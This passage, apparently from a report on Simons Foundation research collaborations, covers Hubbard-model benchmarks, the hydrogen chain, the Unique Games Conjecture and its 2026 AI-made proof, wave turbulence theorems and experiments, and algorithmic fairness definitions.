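H is the total energy. The first sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring sites i and j and over both spin directions σ. The operator c_jσ removes an electron with spin σ from site j, and c†_iσ adds one at site i, so together they move an electron from j to i. The number t sets how much the electrons lower their energy by spreading out in this way. In the second sum, n_i↑ and n_i↓ count the spin-up and spin-down electrons on site i. Their product is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so every doubly occupied site adds U to the total energy.

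One term lowers the energy when electrons move between sites, and the other raises it when two electrons share a site. With two electrons on two sites, the lowest possible energy is (U − √(U² + 16t²))/2. This is −2t without repulsion but only about −0.47t when U is 8t, because the electrons can hardly move without meeting. Nobody has a comparable formula for a large two-dimensional grid.

The two-dimensional version matters because many physicists think it captures the essentials of the cuprates, copper-oxide materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. The hardest and most interesting case has U/t = 8 and seven electrons for every eight sites (1/8 doping). A grid with one electron per site, called "half filled", is much easier.

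### Four teams and a common test

The collaboration began with four teams, according to the Simons Foundation's *Many Electron Problem*. Georges led the team on embedding methods, which solve a small patch of the system in detail and approximate its surroundings. Emanuel Gull of the University of Michigan led the Monte Carlo team. Steven White of the University of California, Irvine, led the team on tensor networks, which compress a quantum state by keeping only the strongest links between its parts. Mark van Schilfgaarde of King's College London led the fourth team, which was to apply the new methods to real materials.

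Because the teams were divided by method, each could easily have chosen problems that suited its own technique and stayed apart from the others. To prevent this, the plan gave the first three teams the Hubbard model as an early target and assigned Gull's team to compare results across methods. At the launch, White said he expected the grant to improve communication between scientists "who largely work in different fields" (Simons Foundation, 2014). In September 2014, at the first working meeting, 29 scientists presented and compared their findings on such models, according to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on the Many Electron Problem Annual Meeting 2014*. The group's first major result was in the original plan, unlike It from Qubit's best-known result, which was on nobody's project list.

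### The 2015 comparison

In *Solutions of the Two Dimensional Hubbard Model* (2015), LeBlanc, Antipov and 23 colleagues compared nine kinds of method over a range of interaction strengths, electron densities and temperatures. Most methods work on a finite grid, so their raw results can differ simply because their grids differ. They therefore considered estimates for an infinite grid, with error bars, the only fair basis for comparison. They also published the finite-grid results so that readers could see how far each group had extrapolated.

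The table shows the lowest energy per site, in units of t, that six of the methods gave at U/t = 8 and zero temperature.

| Method | Main approximation | Half filled | 1/8 doping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary-field Monte Carlo | Away from half filling, a trial state restricts the sampling | −0.5247 ± 0.0002 | −0.766 ± 0.001 |
| Density matrix renormalization group | Limited entanglement, on narrow cylinders | −0.5241 ± 0.0001 | −0.759 ± 0.004 |
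| Density matrix embedding | Small patch in approximate surroundings | −0.5234 ± 0.0010 | −0.749 ± 0.007 |
| Fixed-node Monte Carlo | A trial state fixes the pattern of signs | −0.52315 ± 0.00005 | −0.749 ± 0.002 |
| Coupled cluster | Corrections for one or two electrons at a time | −0.5191 | −0.7123 |
| Projected Hartree–Fock | A few dozen simple states combined | −0.5169 | −0.7094 |

(The last two rows are for finite grids.)

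At half filling, the first four results lie within 0.3% of one another. Auxiliary-field Monte Carlo has no sign problem there and is exact apart from known uncertainties, so it could serve as the standard. At 1/8 doping, the same four results differ by about 2%, and even that figure overstates their agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues did not trust the extrapolation for the second method, which used only two cylinder widths, and warned that the third method's value depended on the shape of the patch.

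In the fixed-node row, the result at half filling is about 0.0015t too high, some thirty times its stated uncertainty. The error bar covers random error and the extrapolation but not the bias from the trial state. A group working alone would have missed that bias, because it became visible only in comparison with the other results.

The study established reliable values for half-filled grids, for weak interactions, and for most cases with far fewer electrons than sites. Anyone with a new method could then test it against these values. LeBlanc and colleagues wrote that preparing the comparison had led several groups to substantially improve their algorithms and error estimates. This is the most direct evidence that the benchmark changed how the members worked, although it comes from the members themselves.

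Energy was a convenient choice because almost every method can calculate it, but it is an imperfect guide to how the electrons behave. At half filling and U/t = 2, embedding and auxiliary-field Monte Carlo gave the same energy to within 0.0001t, but their values for the strength of the magnetism were 0.133 and 0.094. At 1/8 doping, where several different states have nearly the same energy, the study did not determine the ground state.

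### Stripes at 1/8 doping

Zheng, Chung and colleagues (2017), in *Stripe order in the underdoped region of the two-dimensional Hubbard model*, returned to this case with the first three methods in the table and a fourth, infinite projected entangled pair states. The fourth method is a tensor network that represents an endless two-dimensional grid directly.

They used each method to measure another's error. White's method works well on narrow cylinders, so they ran it and auxiliary-field Monte Carlo on the same cylinder to measure the Monte Carlo's bias. The Monte Carlo could handle cylinders 12 sites wide, compared with 7 for White's method, so they used it to measure the effect of a cylinder's narrowness. They tried about 100 combinations of grids and boundary conditions, because a grid of the wrong shape can force electrons into a pattern they would not otherwise form.

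All four energies fell within −0.767 ± 0.004t, about ten times closer together than in 2015. All four methods also gave the same kind of ground state, a pattern of stripes in which the missing electrons, or holes, gather in parallel lines. Between the lines, neighbouring spins point in opposite directions, and this alternation reverses at each line. The favoured spacing between lines was eight sites, which at this doping puts one hole on each site along the line, a "filled" stripe. Spacings from five to eight sites had almost the same energy. Estimates of the difference between five and eight ranged from 0.0005t to 0.0041t.

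The main rival to the stripes was a uniform superconductor of the d-wave type, named after the shape of its electron pairs. Zheng and colleagues found that its energy was about 0.01t per site higher and ruled it out. None of the methods found superconductivity in the eight-site stripes. Agreement among four methods with different weaknesses was much harder to dismiss than a report of stripes from one group, which would have convinced few people because earlier groups with equally sophisticated simulations had disagreed about whether stripes appeared.

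The calculated stripe spacing did not match the spacing in the real materials, which is about 4.3 sites. The mismatch was also useful, because it meant that the simplest Hubbard model leaves out something that matters in the cuprates. Zheng and colleagues suggested that the missing factor could be electrons hopping to more distant sites, or repulsion over longer distances.

### The hydrogen chain

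The Hubbard model reduces each atom to a point, and its electrons repel each other only when they share a site. *Towards the solution of the many-electron problem in real materials* (Motta, Ceperley and colleagues, 2017) compares more than a dozen methods, including several from quantum chemistry, on a system closer to real chemistry: an evenly spaced line of hydrogen atoms. In this system, all the electrons repel one another at every distance and move in continuous space.

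They began with ten atoms and a very crude description of space, a case that has an exact answer. Most results were within about 0.002 Hartree of that answer (a Hartree is about 27 electronvolts). They then lengthened the chain and refined the description of space, and extrapolated both to infinity. Taking the two limits in either order gave the same answer within the errors.

The calculation combined three methods because none was sufficient alone. Auxiliary-field Monte Carlo could handle long chains and fine descriptions but had a bias of unknown size. White's method was nearly exact on coarser descriptions, so the difference between the two methods' results there gave a correction for the bias. A third method, which works directly in continuous space, confirmed the result for widely spaced atoms. The chain was most stable with atoms 1.859 ± 0.003 Bohr apart (a Bohr is about half an ångström),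 at an energy of −0.5659 ± 0.0003 Hartree per atom.

The comparison also showed where each method fails. For example, one popular version of coupled cluster was extremely accurate up to a spacing of about 2 Bohr but broke down beyond it. At the two shortest spacings, the extrapolation was unreliable, so Motta and colleagues used a single method instead, with an estimated error. They also left open how charge and magnetism are arranged along the chain.

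### What made the benchmarks possible

All of this depended on a problem that everyone could state identically. Once two groups had fixed U/t, the density and the temperature, they could be sure they were calculating the same thing. Alignment theory may not have an agreed model, in which case it would have to settle on one first.

Researchers could also check the answers without knowing them in advance. Small systems and half-filled grids have exact or nearly exact solutions. Some methods compute the energy of a trial state, which can never be below the true minimum, so the lower of two such results is always closer to it. And because the methods made different approximations, they were unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

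A benchmark also coordinates the people in a collaboration without much management. The director didn't have to choose a winner. Each professor could keep the method he or she had built a career on, and the comparison showed everyone where each method needed work.

### What the grant paid for

All three papers acknowledge the Simons Foundation, unlike the two black hole papers of 2019. Each of the three also had other funders. The 2015 comparison lists US, Italian and Chinese grants, and several of the hydrogen study's authors received money from the US National Science Foundation or Energy Department.

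The stripe paper is the most specific about its funding. The collaboration supported seven of its ten authors. The European Research Council funded Philippe Corboz of Amsterdam, and German funders supported Georg Ehlers and Reinhard Noack of Marburg. Corboz supplied one of the four methods, so the collaboration's strongest joint result depended on a specialist it did not fund.

Some of this cooperation might have happened anyway. *Many Body Methods from Chemistry to Physics* (Millis 2016) reports that Millis had already run a network on such methods for the US Energy Department from 2011 to 2015. Still, comparing methods is unrewarding work for any one group, which risks finding that its own method is worse than it had claimed. By making comparison part of the plan, the grant probably had a larger effect on this work than on research the members already wanted to do.

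### A permanent centre, and nine years

In January 2017, before the grant's first four years were over, the foundation announced a Center for Computational Quantum Physics at the Flatiron Institute, its own research institute in New York. The centre opened that September with Georges as director and Millis as co-director, and was to have up to 60 staff and visitors.

The case for it was that good algorithms and software take years of continuous work. Universities reward papers more than code, and a collaboration that gives each professor about one postdoc can't keep a team of programmers together. In the Simons Foundation interview *New Concepts and Computational Methods To Tackle Quantum Nature of Matter* (2017), Millis said that to choose a subject, the foundation held half-day meetings with six to eight experts on each possible topic. For this one it already had the collaboration, which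 covered part of the same ground. Georges had impressed the organisers while they were setting it up, and the collaboration had in effect given the foundation a long time to assess him as a possible director.

Millis directed the collaboration while also serving as the foundation's associate director for physics, a post he held until 2017, according to *Andrew Millis CV*. The foundation's pages about the grant don't explain how it kept the two roles separate. By the end of the collaboration, four of its 18 listed members (Millis, Georges, Olivier Parcollet and Shiwei Zhang) had posts at the centre, according to the Simons Foundation's *The Many Electron Problem*.

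The link with the centre seems a likelier reason for the grant's two extra years than the pandemic, since Algorithms and Geometry, which also began in 2014, ended on schedule in 2021. The foundation had committed itself to the subject indefinitely and had put the collaboration's leaders in charge, so it would have been odd to fail them at the renewal review. The group was still active in June 2022, when Millis organised an event for it that was open to applicants, according to Rodgers (2021), in *Simons Collaboration on the Many Electron Problem*.

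### Where the problem stands in 2026

Researchers now often represent the quantum state with neural networks, which can handle grids of more than a thousand sites. For the simplest Hubbard model at 1/8 doping, the main finding of 2017 has held up fairly well. *Neural quantum states in condensed matter*, a review from August 2026, reports a consensus on filled stripes eight sites apart.

The margin is much smaller than it looked, however. Chen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme competition between stripes and superconductivity in the hole-doped Hubbard model*, found that a uniform superconductor and a striped state were almost equal in energy. The superconductor was lower by 0.0003t per site on a 16-by-16 grid, and the stripes were lower by 0.0006t on a 32-by-32 grid. In 2017 the gap was estimated at about 0.01t. Garnet Chan, a senior author of the stripe paper, also co-wrote this one.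 It notes that the spread between methods in 2017 was larger than the energy differences between stripe spacings.

The 2017 energies may also have been slightly off. Sandro Sorella, another of the collaboration's investigators, later estimated −0.7605t for an infinite grid, just outside the range in which all four methods had agreed. *Multi-reference variational states resolve stripe selection and local d-wave pairing* (Shang and Yang, 2026) uses his estimate as a benchmark. If Sorella was right, all four results were slightly too low, an error hidden by the agreement between independent methods.

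Researchers still disagree about the version closer to real cuprates, in which electrons can also hop diagonally. *Superconductivity in the two-dimensional Hubbard model revealed by neural quantum states* (2025) found superconductivity together with partly filled stripes once the diagonal hopping was strong enough. Chen and colleagues again found several states nearly tied. The disagreement may arise partly because a trial state built from electron pairs can bias the result toward superconductivity. Shang and Yang built theirs from unpaired electrons and found stripes four sites apart, close to the spacing in real materials. This supports one of the explanations Zheng and colleagues offered. Electrons paired up locally along these stripes, but Shang and Yang could not detect the pairing from one stripe to the next. Their uncertainties still allow weak superconductivity.

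## Algorithms and Geometry, and Wave Turbulence: collaborations aimed at theorems

It should be easier to tell whether a collaboration has succeeded when it aims at theorems, because a correct proof settles the question it answers. Physicists, by contrast, still argue about islands in black holes and stripes in the Hubbard model. Algorithms and Geometry, which ran from 2014 to 2021 under Assaf Naor, studied the mathematics of fast algorithms and their limits. Wave Turbulence, which began in 2019 under Jalal Shatah of New York University (NYU), studies how large numbers of weak waves exchange energy. Each is linked to a celebrated theorem. But in October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-made proof of a conjecture that people around Algorithms and Geometry had got halfway to proving, which makes the purpose of such a grant less clear.

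### Nine research days a year

The Simons Foundation (2014) launched Algorithms and Geometry with investigators from Princeton University, NYU and the Institute for Advanced Study, which are close enough together for day trips. The whole group met for nine research days a year. Most of the work took place between those days in much smaller groups, according to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on Algorithms and Geometry Annual Meeting 2021* (2021). The grant also supported postdocs, doctoral students and visitors.

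The group worked on the limits of computation, the geometry of networks and ways of storing data, without a single target. It developed some concepts before they had any application.

One project concerned nearest neighbour search, in which a computer stores a large collection of points and must quickly find one that is almost as close to a new point as the closest. For points with many coordinates and unusual measures of distance, every known method had an error factor that grew as a fixed power of the number of coordinates. Members first formulated a geometric conjecture that would have ruled out a better method. They then disproved it, which led them to a method whose error factor grows more slowly than any such power.

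Other results were closer to well-known problems. Members worked out, up to small factors, how well a standard technique approximates Sparsest Cut, the problem of dividing a network so that few links cross between the parts. Alexandr Andoni and a co-author found a fast way to estimate edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. The best-known result the foundation credits to the collaboration concerns the Unique Games Conjecture.

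### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed this conjecture in 2002, while he was a doctoral student. It is about puzzles with many variables, each of which takes one of k values, and many constraints, each of which links two variables. A constraint is "unique" if every value of one variable leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. In the following small puzzle k is 7, and the arithmetic starts again at 0 after 6, so 8 counts as 1:

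y = 2x

z = 2y

x = 2z + 1

The first two equations give z = 4x. The last one then becomes x = 8x + 1, which is the same as x = x + 1, so no values satisfy all of them. Any two equations can hold together, so the best solution satisfies two thirds of the constraints.

A puzzle with a perfect solution is easy to solve, because one can try each of the seven values of x, and each choice determines the other values. The puzzle is harder when even the best solution violates a few constraints, because nobody knows in advance which ones to ignore.

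The conjecture is that this trouble is severe. In the form that Discopal's *Unique games conjecture* gives, for any small numbers ε and δ there is some k for which it is NP-hard to tell apart two types of puzzle:

- those in which some solution satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints;
- those in which no solution satisfies more than δ of them.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Almost all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems. Random guessing satisfies 1/k of the constraints on average, so k has to be at least 1/δ. If ε and δ are both 1%, the claim is that no fast method can reliably distinguish a puzzle that is 99% solvable from one that is at most 1% solvable.

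Few people need to solve such puzzles, but the conjecture became famous because it implies limits on approximate solutions to more useful problems. One example is Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Finding the best split is NP-hard, so computer scientists settle for a good one.

The best known method uses semidefinite programming. It replaces each point with an arrow of length one in a space of many dimensions and turns the arrows so that linked ones point as far apart as possible. A random plane through the centre then divides the arrows into two groups. If two linked arrows are at an angle θ, the plane separates them with probability θ/π, while the arrow version of the problem gave that link a score of (1 − cos θ)/2. The ratio

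(θ/π) ÷ ((1 − cos θ)/2)

is lowest at about 134°, where it is 0.878. So the method finds, on average, at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links.

For years nobody could improve on 87.8%. Khot and colleagues showed in the 2000s that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, any better guarantee is NP-hard. Prasad Raghavendra then extended the argument to a very wide class of problems. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse*, even slightly beating semidefinite programming would then be NP-hard for a whole series of optimisation problems. This single conjecture would explain why so many attempts at better algorithms had failed.

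### Halfway, in 2018

Khot, Minzer and Safra (2018) completed the proof of a weaker statement, the 2-to-2 Games Conjecture, in *Pseudorandom Sets in Grassmann Graph have Near-Perfect Expansion*. Its constraints are looser because they match pairs of values for one variable with pairs for the other, so each value of one variable leaves two acceptable values for the other. The theorem shows that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles of this type in which almost all constraints can be satisfied together from ones in which almost none can.

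Most of the difficulty lay in a question about a network called the Grassmann graph. Its points are all the subspaces of a given dimension inside a larger space whose coordinates are 0s and 1s, and a link joins two subspaces if they overlap in all but one dimension. For most sets of points, nearly all links lead out of the set. One exception is the set of all subspaces that contain a chosen vector, where about half the links stay inside. Khot and colleagues proved that every exception resembles this one, in that it contains a non-negligible fraction of the points in some slightly smaller Grassmann graph within the large one.

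This was the missing piece because the proof turns a hard problem into a table of answers, one for each subspace, and checks whether overlapping subspaces have matching answers. If a table often passes the check, then many of the links from some set of subspaces stay within that set, and by the theorem the set must be dense in some small region. One can then recover a solution to the original problem from that region.

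The result amounts to half of the Unique Games conjecture. Choosing one of each pair of acceptable values at random turns a 2-to-2 puzzle into a unique one and keeps about half the constraints satisfied. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish unique puzzles that are just under 50% solvable from ones that are almost unsolvable. Khot's conjecture makes the same claim with nearly 100% in place of 50%. According to the foundation, every limit that others had derived from the conjecture now held as a theorem, with a loss of a factor of two.

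In comments on *Pseudorandom Sets in Grassmann Graph have Near-Perfect Expansion*, Oded Goldreich was most impressed by another consequence, that the difficulty of Unique Games lies somewhere between easy and fully exponential. Natural problems of that kind are rare. Unique Games is now known to be NP-hard at 49.99% against 0.1%, but Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer had already found a method for it that, though slow, is much faster than trying everything.

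### The full proof, in 2026

On the morning of September 11, 2026, a friend texted Dor Minzer, by then a professor at MIT, to ask whether he was about to settle the Unique Games Conjecture. He thought it was a joke. More messages followed with a rumour that OpenAI had a proof, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts. (The Simons Foundation supports the magazine, which is editorially independent.)

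Minzer and two doctoral students had an important result of their own that they had not finished writing up. Three days later they posted it as the 95-page *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), with a note on the first page that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not what they wanted. One consequence is that even when three colours are enough to colour a network so that neighbours differ, finding such a colouring with any larger fixed number of colours is NP-hard. Minzer had spent seven years on related problems, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

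OpenAI began training the model on August 28, and by September 21 it had resolved more than 100 open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems, including a full proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a result on 2-to-1 games that is stronger than the MIT group's. Three other manuscripts soon had to be withdrawn because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of those three came with a version for Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Unique Games proof has a Lean version, which runs to 475 files and covers the full statement.

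Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, explains how the proof closes the gap that the 2018 theorem left. A proof of this type needs a code, which represents each value by a long table, and random noise to test the table. A genuine table has to pass the test almost every time for the puzzle to be nearly 100% solvable, and a false table has to fail often, but earlier codes could not meet both requirements.

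OpenAI's model built a larger hidden space V around the space K of possible values, with a decoding rule C that turns each point of V into a value. The rule satisfies

C(x + k) = C(x) + k

for every k in K, so shifting a point by k shifts the decoded value by the same amount. The rule is not linear, and the model chose a noise that rarely changes C(x). Linear functions, however, do detect this noise. Any sufficiently large family of them registers it with a probability of at least 1/8. A false table that survives must therefore have a simple structure, and tables with a simple structure are what the 2018 theorem on the Grassmann graph can handle. The model used that theorem unchanged.

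Barak, Steurer and Pravesh Kothari had tried to get past the same obstacle in 2018 with a more complicated type of test, but could not combine it with the rest of the argument. The model kept the simple test and changed the noise. Its prompt was about the limits of semidefinite programming, and it arrived at Unique Games as an intermediate step.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, gave Aaronson her first impressions that evening. She found the code "completely new" and bizarre, and the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. She also noticed that, besides proving the Unique Games Conjecture, OpenAI's model had proved the best possible limits for Max-Cut and similar problems directly, without relying on the conjecture. Those limits were the main results people had wanted the conjecture for.

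### What the wave kinetic equation predicts

Wave Turbulence started from a different position. Physicists already had an equation that they trusted, and mathematicians wanted to know whether it was true.

To forecast tomorrow's sea, nobody needs to know the position of every crest. It is enough to know how much wave energy there is at each wavelength and in each direction. The wave kinetic equation predicts how this distribution changes as the waves interact. If k stands for a wavelength and direction, n_k for the average squared height of such waves and ω_k for their frequency, the equation for interactions among four waves has the form

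∂n_k/∂t = C ∫ [n_2 n_3 (n_1 + n_k) − n_1 n_k (n_2 + n_3)] δ(k + k_1 − k_2 − k_3) δ(ω_k + ω_1 − ω_2 − ω_3) dk_1 dk_2 dk_3

In the simplest models C is a constant. The first term in the square brackets counts exchanges in which waves 2 and 3 feed waves 1 and k, and the second counts the reverse exchanges. The δ factors allow only exchanges that preserve the total wave vector and the total frequency, just as collisions between billiard balls preserve momentum and energy. If all four waves are equally strong, the two terms cancel. If there are no waves of type k at first, the second term is zero and the other waves start to create them.

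In 1929, Rudolf Peierls wrote down an equation of this type for vibrations in crystals, and in the 1960s Klaus Hasselmann derived one for ocean waves. Daily forecasts of the sea surface now depend on the theory, according to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on Wave Turbulence Annual Meeting 2021*.

The physicists' derivation expands the motion in powers of the interaction strength, keeps the first terms that do not average out, and assumes that the positions of the crests stay random relative to one another. This is plausible for weak waves, and the predictions were useful enough that few users worried. But the interactions create correlations between the waves, and nobody had shown that the infinitely many neglected terms remain small for long enough.

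How long is long enough depends on the strength of the interaction, α. Single exchanges mostly cancel, so the distribution changes at a rate of about α² and takes a time of around

T = 1/α²

to change substantially. Physicists call this the kinetic time. If α is 0.01, then T is 10,000 units. After 100 units the distribution has changed by only about 1%, and a theorem that stopped there would cover a period in which the equation predicts almost nothing. A useful proof has to reach at least a fixed fraction of T, however weak the waves are.

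### From waves to Hilbert's sixth problem

Around the time the grant began, Shatah, Zaher Hani and two colleagues had derived the wave kinetic equation only for times much shorter than the kinetic time. In 2021 Hani and Yu Deng proved it up to a small fixed fraction of the kinetic time for the cubic nonlinear Schrödinger equation, a standard simplified model. This was the first full derivation of the wave kinetic equation for a nonlinear wave.

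Each term in the expansion corresponds to a diagram showing which waves interacted, and the number of diagrams grows very quickly with the number of interactions. At the kinetic time, a simple estimate no longer shows that the contributions from diagrams with many interactions are small. Deng and Hani sorted the diagrams by shape, proved that most contribute very little, and found that the most problematic ones cancel one another.

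In 2023 they extended the proof to any length of time for which the kinetic equation has a well-behaved solution. They divided the time into short intervals and tracked the connections that had built up among the waves, instead of assuming that the waves were random again at the start of each interval.

The same idea worked for gases. Boltzmann's equation of 1872 is the counterpart of the wave kinetic equation for colliding molecules. Oscar Lanford derived it from the motion of hard spheres in 1975, but only for a fraction of the average time between collisions. Deng, Hani and Xiao Ma removed that limit in 2024, and in 2025 they derived the equations of fluid flow from the same spheres. David Hilbert had asked for such a derivation of the behavior of continuous matter from that of atoms in 1900, as part of his sixth problem. Their theorem covers dilute gases of hard spheres. The rest of the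 problem, which calls for axioms for physics in general, is too vague to be declared solved.

Deng won a Fields Medal in 2026. This line of work was a scientific success, although ocean waves obey more complicated equations than the model in the 2021 proof. Forecasters mainly gained confidence from the work rather than new numbers.

### Experiments that test the assumptions

The Wave Turbulence collaboration included both mathematicians and experimenters. The Simons Foundation's *Wave Turbulence* describes a plan to "question all assumptions and approximations" of the theory in its first large coordinated study.

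A theorem about weak waves in an ever larger space doesn't establish what happens in a real tank, where waves are moderately strong and the walls allow only certain wavelengths. Experiments were most useful for studying these conditions. According to the Simons Foundation's *2024 Simons Collaboration on Wave Turbulence Annual Meeting*, one group studied internal gravity waves, which travel inside a fluid whose density changes with depth. The group suppressed the separate wavelengths that the walls favour, to get closer to the theory's conditions, and used larger experiments to push the waves until they broke. Others studied surface waves in a large tank while reducing the water's depth, and waves on a ring of fluid.

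Some of the work is about how the theory stops applying. A paper listed on the collaboration's website (Shatah, 2019) follows surface waves that move in one direction until they turn into shock waves. The foundation said in 2022 that members had made "significant progress validating certain aspects" of the theory. This claim is more modest than Deng and Hani's, but a proof could not have established it.

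### How much the grants caused

Proofs make it easy to see what people achieved, but they don't help explain why. The foundation wrote that progress towards the Unique Games Conjecture was "achieved at A&G", which gives the collaboration generous credit. Khot worked at NYU, one of the collaboration's first institutions. Steurer, who supplied a step in the 2018 proof with Barak and Kothari, was a principal investigator and spoke at the *Simons Collaboration on Algorithms and Geometry 2015 Annual Meeting*. But Minzer and Muli Safra were at Tel Aviv University, and the problem was among the most famous in the field well before 2014, so these people would surely have worked on it anyway.

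The director, Assaf Naor, had also established his reputation before the grant started. He had already won the Salem Prize, the European Mathematical Society Prize and the Bôcher Memorial Prize, according to Blavatnik Awards' *Assaf Naor*. The nearest neighbour result is better evidence that the collaboration mattered, because it needed geometers and algorithm designers together and no list of famous problems would have led them to it. However, the only account of how the result came about is the group's own.

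For Wave Turbulence, part of the question is who belonged to the collaboration. ENS de Lyon's *Simons Foundation supports international collaboration on wave turbulence* (2019) lists Michigan among the project's original universities. Hani was a professor there and spoke at the 2021 meeting, so he was probably a funded member. Ma also worked at Michigan, but Deng was at the University of Southern California, which is not on the list.

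The US National Science Foundation also funded work on the mathematical foundations of wave turbulence through two grants described in the database Grantome, one of which specifically included deriving the kinetic equation. Hani and Shatah were already working together on the problem before the Simons money arrived. The theorem would very likely have come without that money, perhaps somewhat later. It is much less likely that experimenters in Grenoble and Paris would have kept meeting analysts from New York and Massachusetts for years.

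The foundation evidently liked the results. It extended the grant by three years and added $6 million to the original $8 million, according to the profile of Andrea Nahmod, a principal investigator at the University of Massachusetts. This is the tenth known renewal, and there are no known refusals.

### What is left for a human collaboration to do

One view is that the 2026 proofs have destroyed most of the value of grants like these. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in its release used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. An MPS collaboration can spend $2 million a year. The comparison is unfair because the three hours leave out the cost of training the model and the decades of human mathematics it learned from, but even a much fairer comparison would not favour the professors.

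The overlap with Algorithms and Geometry is also uncomfortably large. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the computer science in the release, which includes Unique Games and new results on Sparsest Cut and edit distance. The release also covers analysis. One of the 38 families that Xie surveyed is on the Vlasov–Maxwell equations, a kinetic theory of charged particles.

Theorists had anticipated this. In August, after an earlier batch of OpenAI results solved a problem he had spent years on as a student, Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he felt the importance of these questions "in my bones". Earlier AI results had been on problems he cared about less. This is worst for the young researchers who take up most of a collaboration's budget. A postdoc who needs two years to solve a precisely stated problem now has to worry that a company will publish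 the answer first.

Small teams can also do more. In November a single author published *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut and for Max-k-Cut with Small k* (2026), on the version of Max-Cut with three or more groups. Anthropic's Claude proposed the main ideas, ran the searches and drafted the text, while the author directed and checked the research. This seems to weaken the case for paying twenty people to pool their skills.

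Tao and 24 other Fields medallists, including Deng, take the opposite view in a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until a student could learn them. If proofs arrive faster than anyone can absorb them, solving a problem may no longer lead to that understanding.

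The medallists have an interest in this conclusion, since it preserves a role for mathematicians. But the reception of the Unique Games proof supports it, because the day after the proof's release, Aaronson knew of nobody who had understood it. OpenAI itself has promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI results, which is close to what the Simons Foundation already funds.

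In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees with the medallists about the danger and expects their objections to age badly. He points out that mathematicians have long accepted proofs that no individual can fully absorb. But he also thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces. A Simons Collaboration is roughly that kind of group.

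Understanding is less certain to remain a human speciality. Moshkovitz had to ask an OpenAI model to collect the new code's properties from all over the paper. Xie used AI to read each of the 38 families and pick out reusable methods, and has already applied one to prove another theorem about circuits. Choosing problems may not remain a human speciality either, since the model reached Unique Games on its own from a different question. But if the aim is for people to understand something, an AI can help them learn it but can't do the learning for them, and a group that meets regularly is a good way to learn.

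On balance, it has become hard to justify a collaboration whose main promise is to prove a precisely stated conjecture. Better candidates are projects like the nearest neighbour work, where members had to discover which question to ask, and the wave tank experiments, where the answer came from observing water. Explaining AI-made proofs could be a third kind, and it would fit the foundation's demand for a significant new development in the field. Unique Games offers a starting point, because Moshkovitz still suspects that a proof exists with a different, more natural code based on half-spaces.

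## The Theory of Algorithmic Fairness: making a disputed value precise

The Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness studies when programs that score people treat them fairly. Such a program might estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan or commit another crime. Omer Reingold, a computer scientist at Stanford, has directed the collaboration since its funding began in January 2021. Unlike Algorithms and Geometry, which had famous conjectures to work on, it had to work out its question first, because fairness had no agreed definition. A speaker at a 2018 conference had listed 21 competing definitions.

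The Simons Foundation's *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) promised "firm mathematical foundations" and a "widely accepted understanding" of the subject. It also listed harder cases a theory should cover, such as faulty data, people who game the system, and fair components that combine into an unfair whole.

Thirteen PIs in theoretical computer science shared $2 million a year, or about $154,000 each, according to the Simons Foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness* (2021). They include Jon Kleinberg of Cornell, Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania, Katrina Ligett of the Hebrew University and Guy Rothblum of the Weizmann Institute. The group holds weekly seminars and monthly meetings.

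The grant's first four years ended around the start of 2025. The group met again in February 2026, and the Simons Foundation's *2027 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* announces a sixth meeting for February 2027. The foundation has evidently extended the grant, which makes this the eleventh known renewal.

### Two reasonable definitions that conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because in each group about the same share of defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair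 prediction with disparate impact*, examined data on 6,150 defendants and found that both sides' factual claims were correct.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A program gives each person in two groups a score of 0.8 or 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Score of 0.8 | 50, of whom 40 reoffend | 20, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Score of 0.2 | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
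| Base rate (share who reoffend) | 50% | 32% |
| High scores among those who don't reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Low scores among those who do | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The score is calibrated in both groups, meaning that 80% of people who score 0.8 reoffend, and 20% of people who score 0.2 do. But among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are more than three times as likely to get a high score as those in group B.

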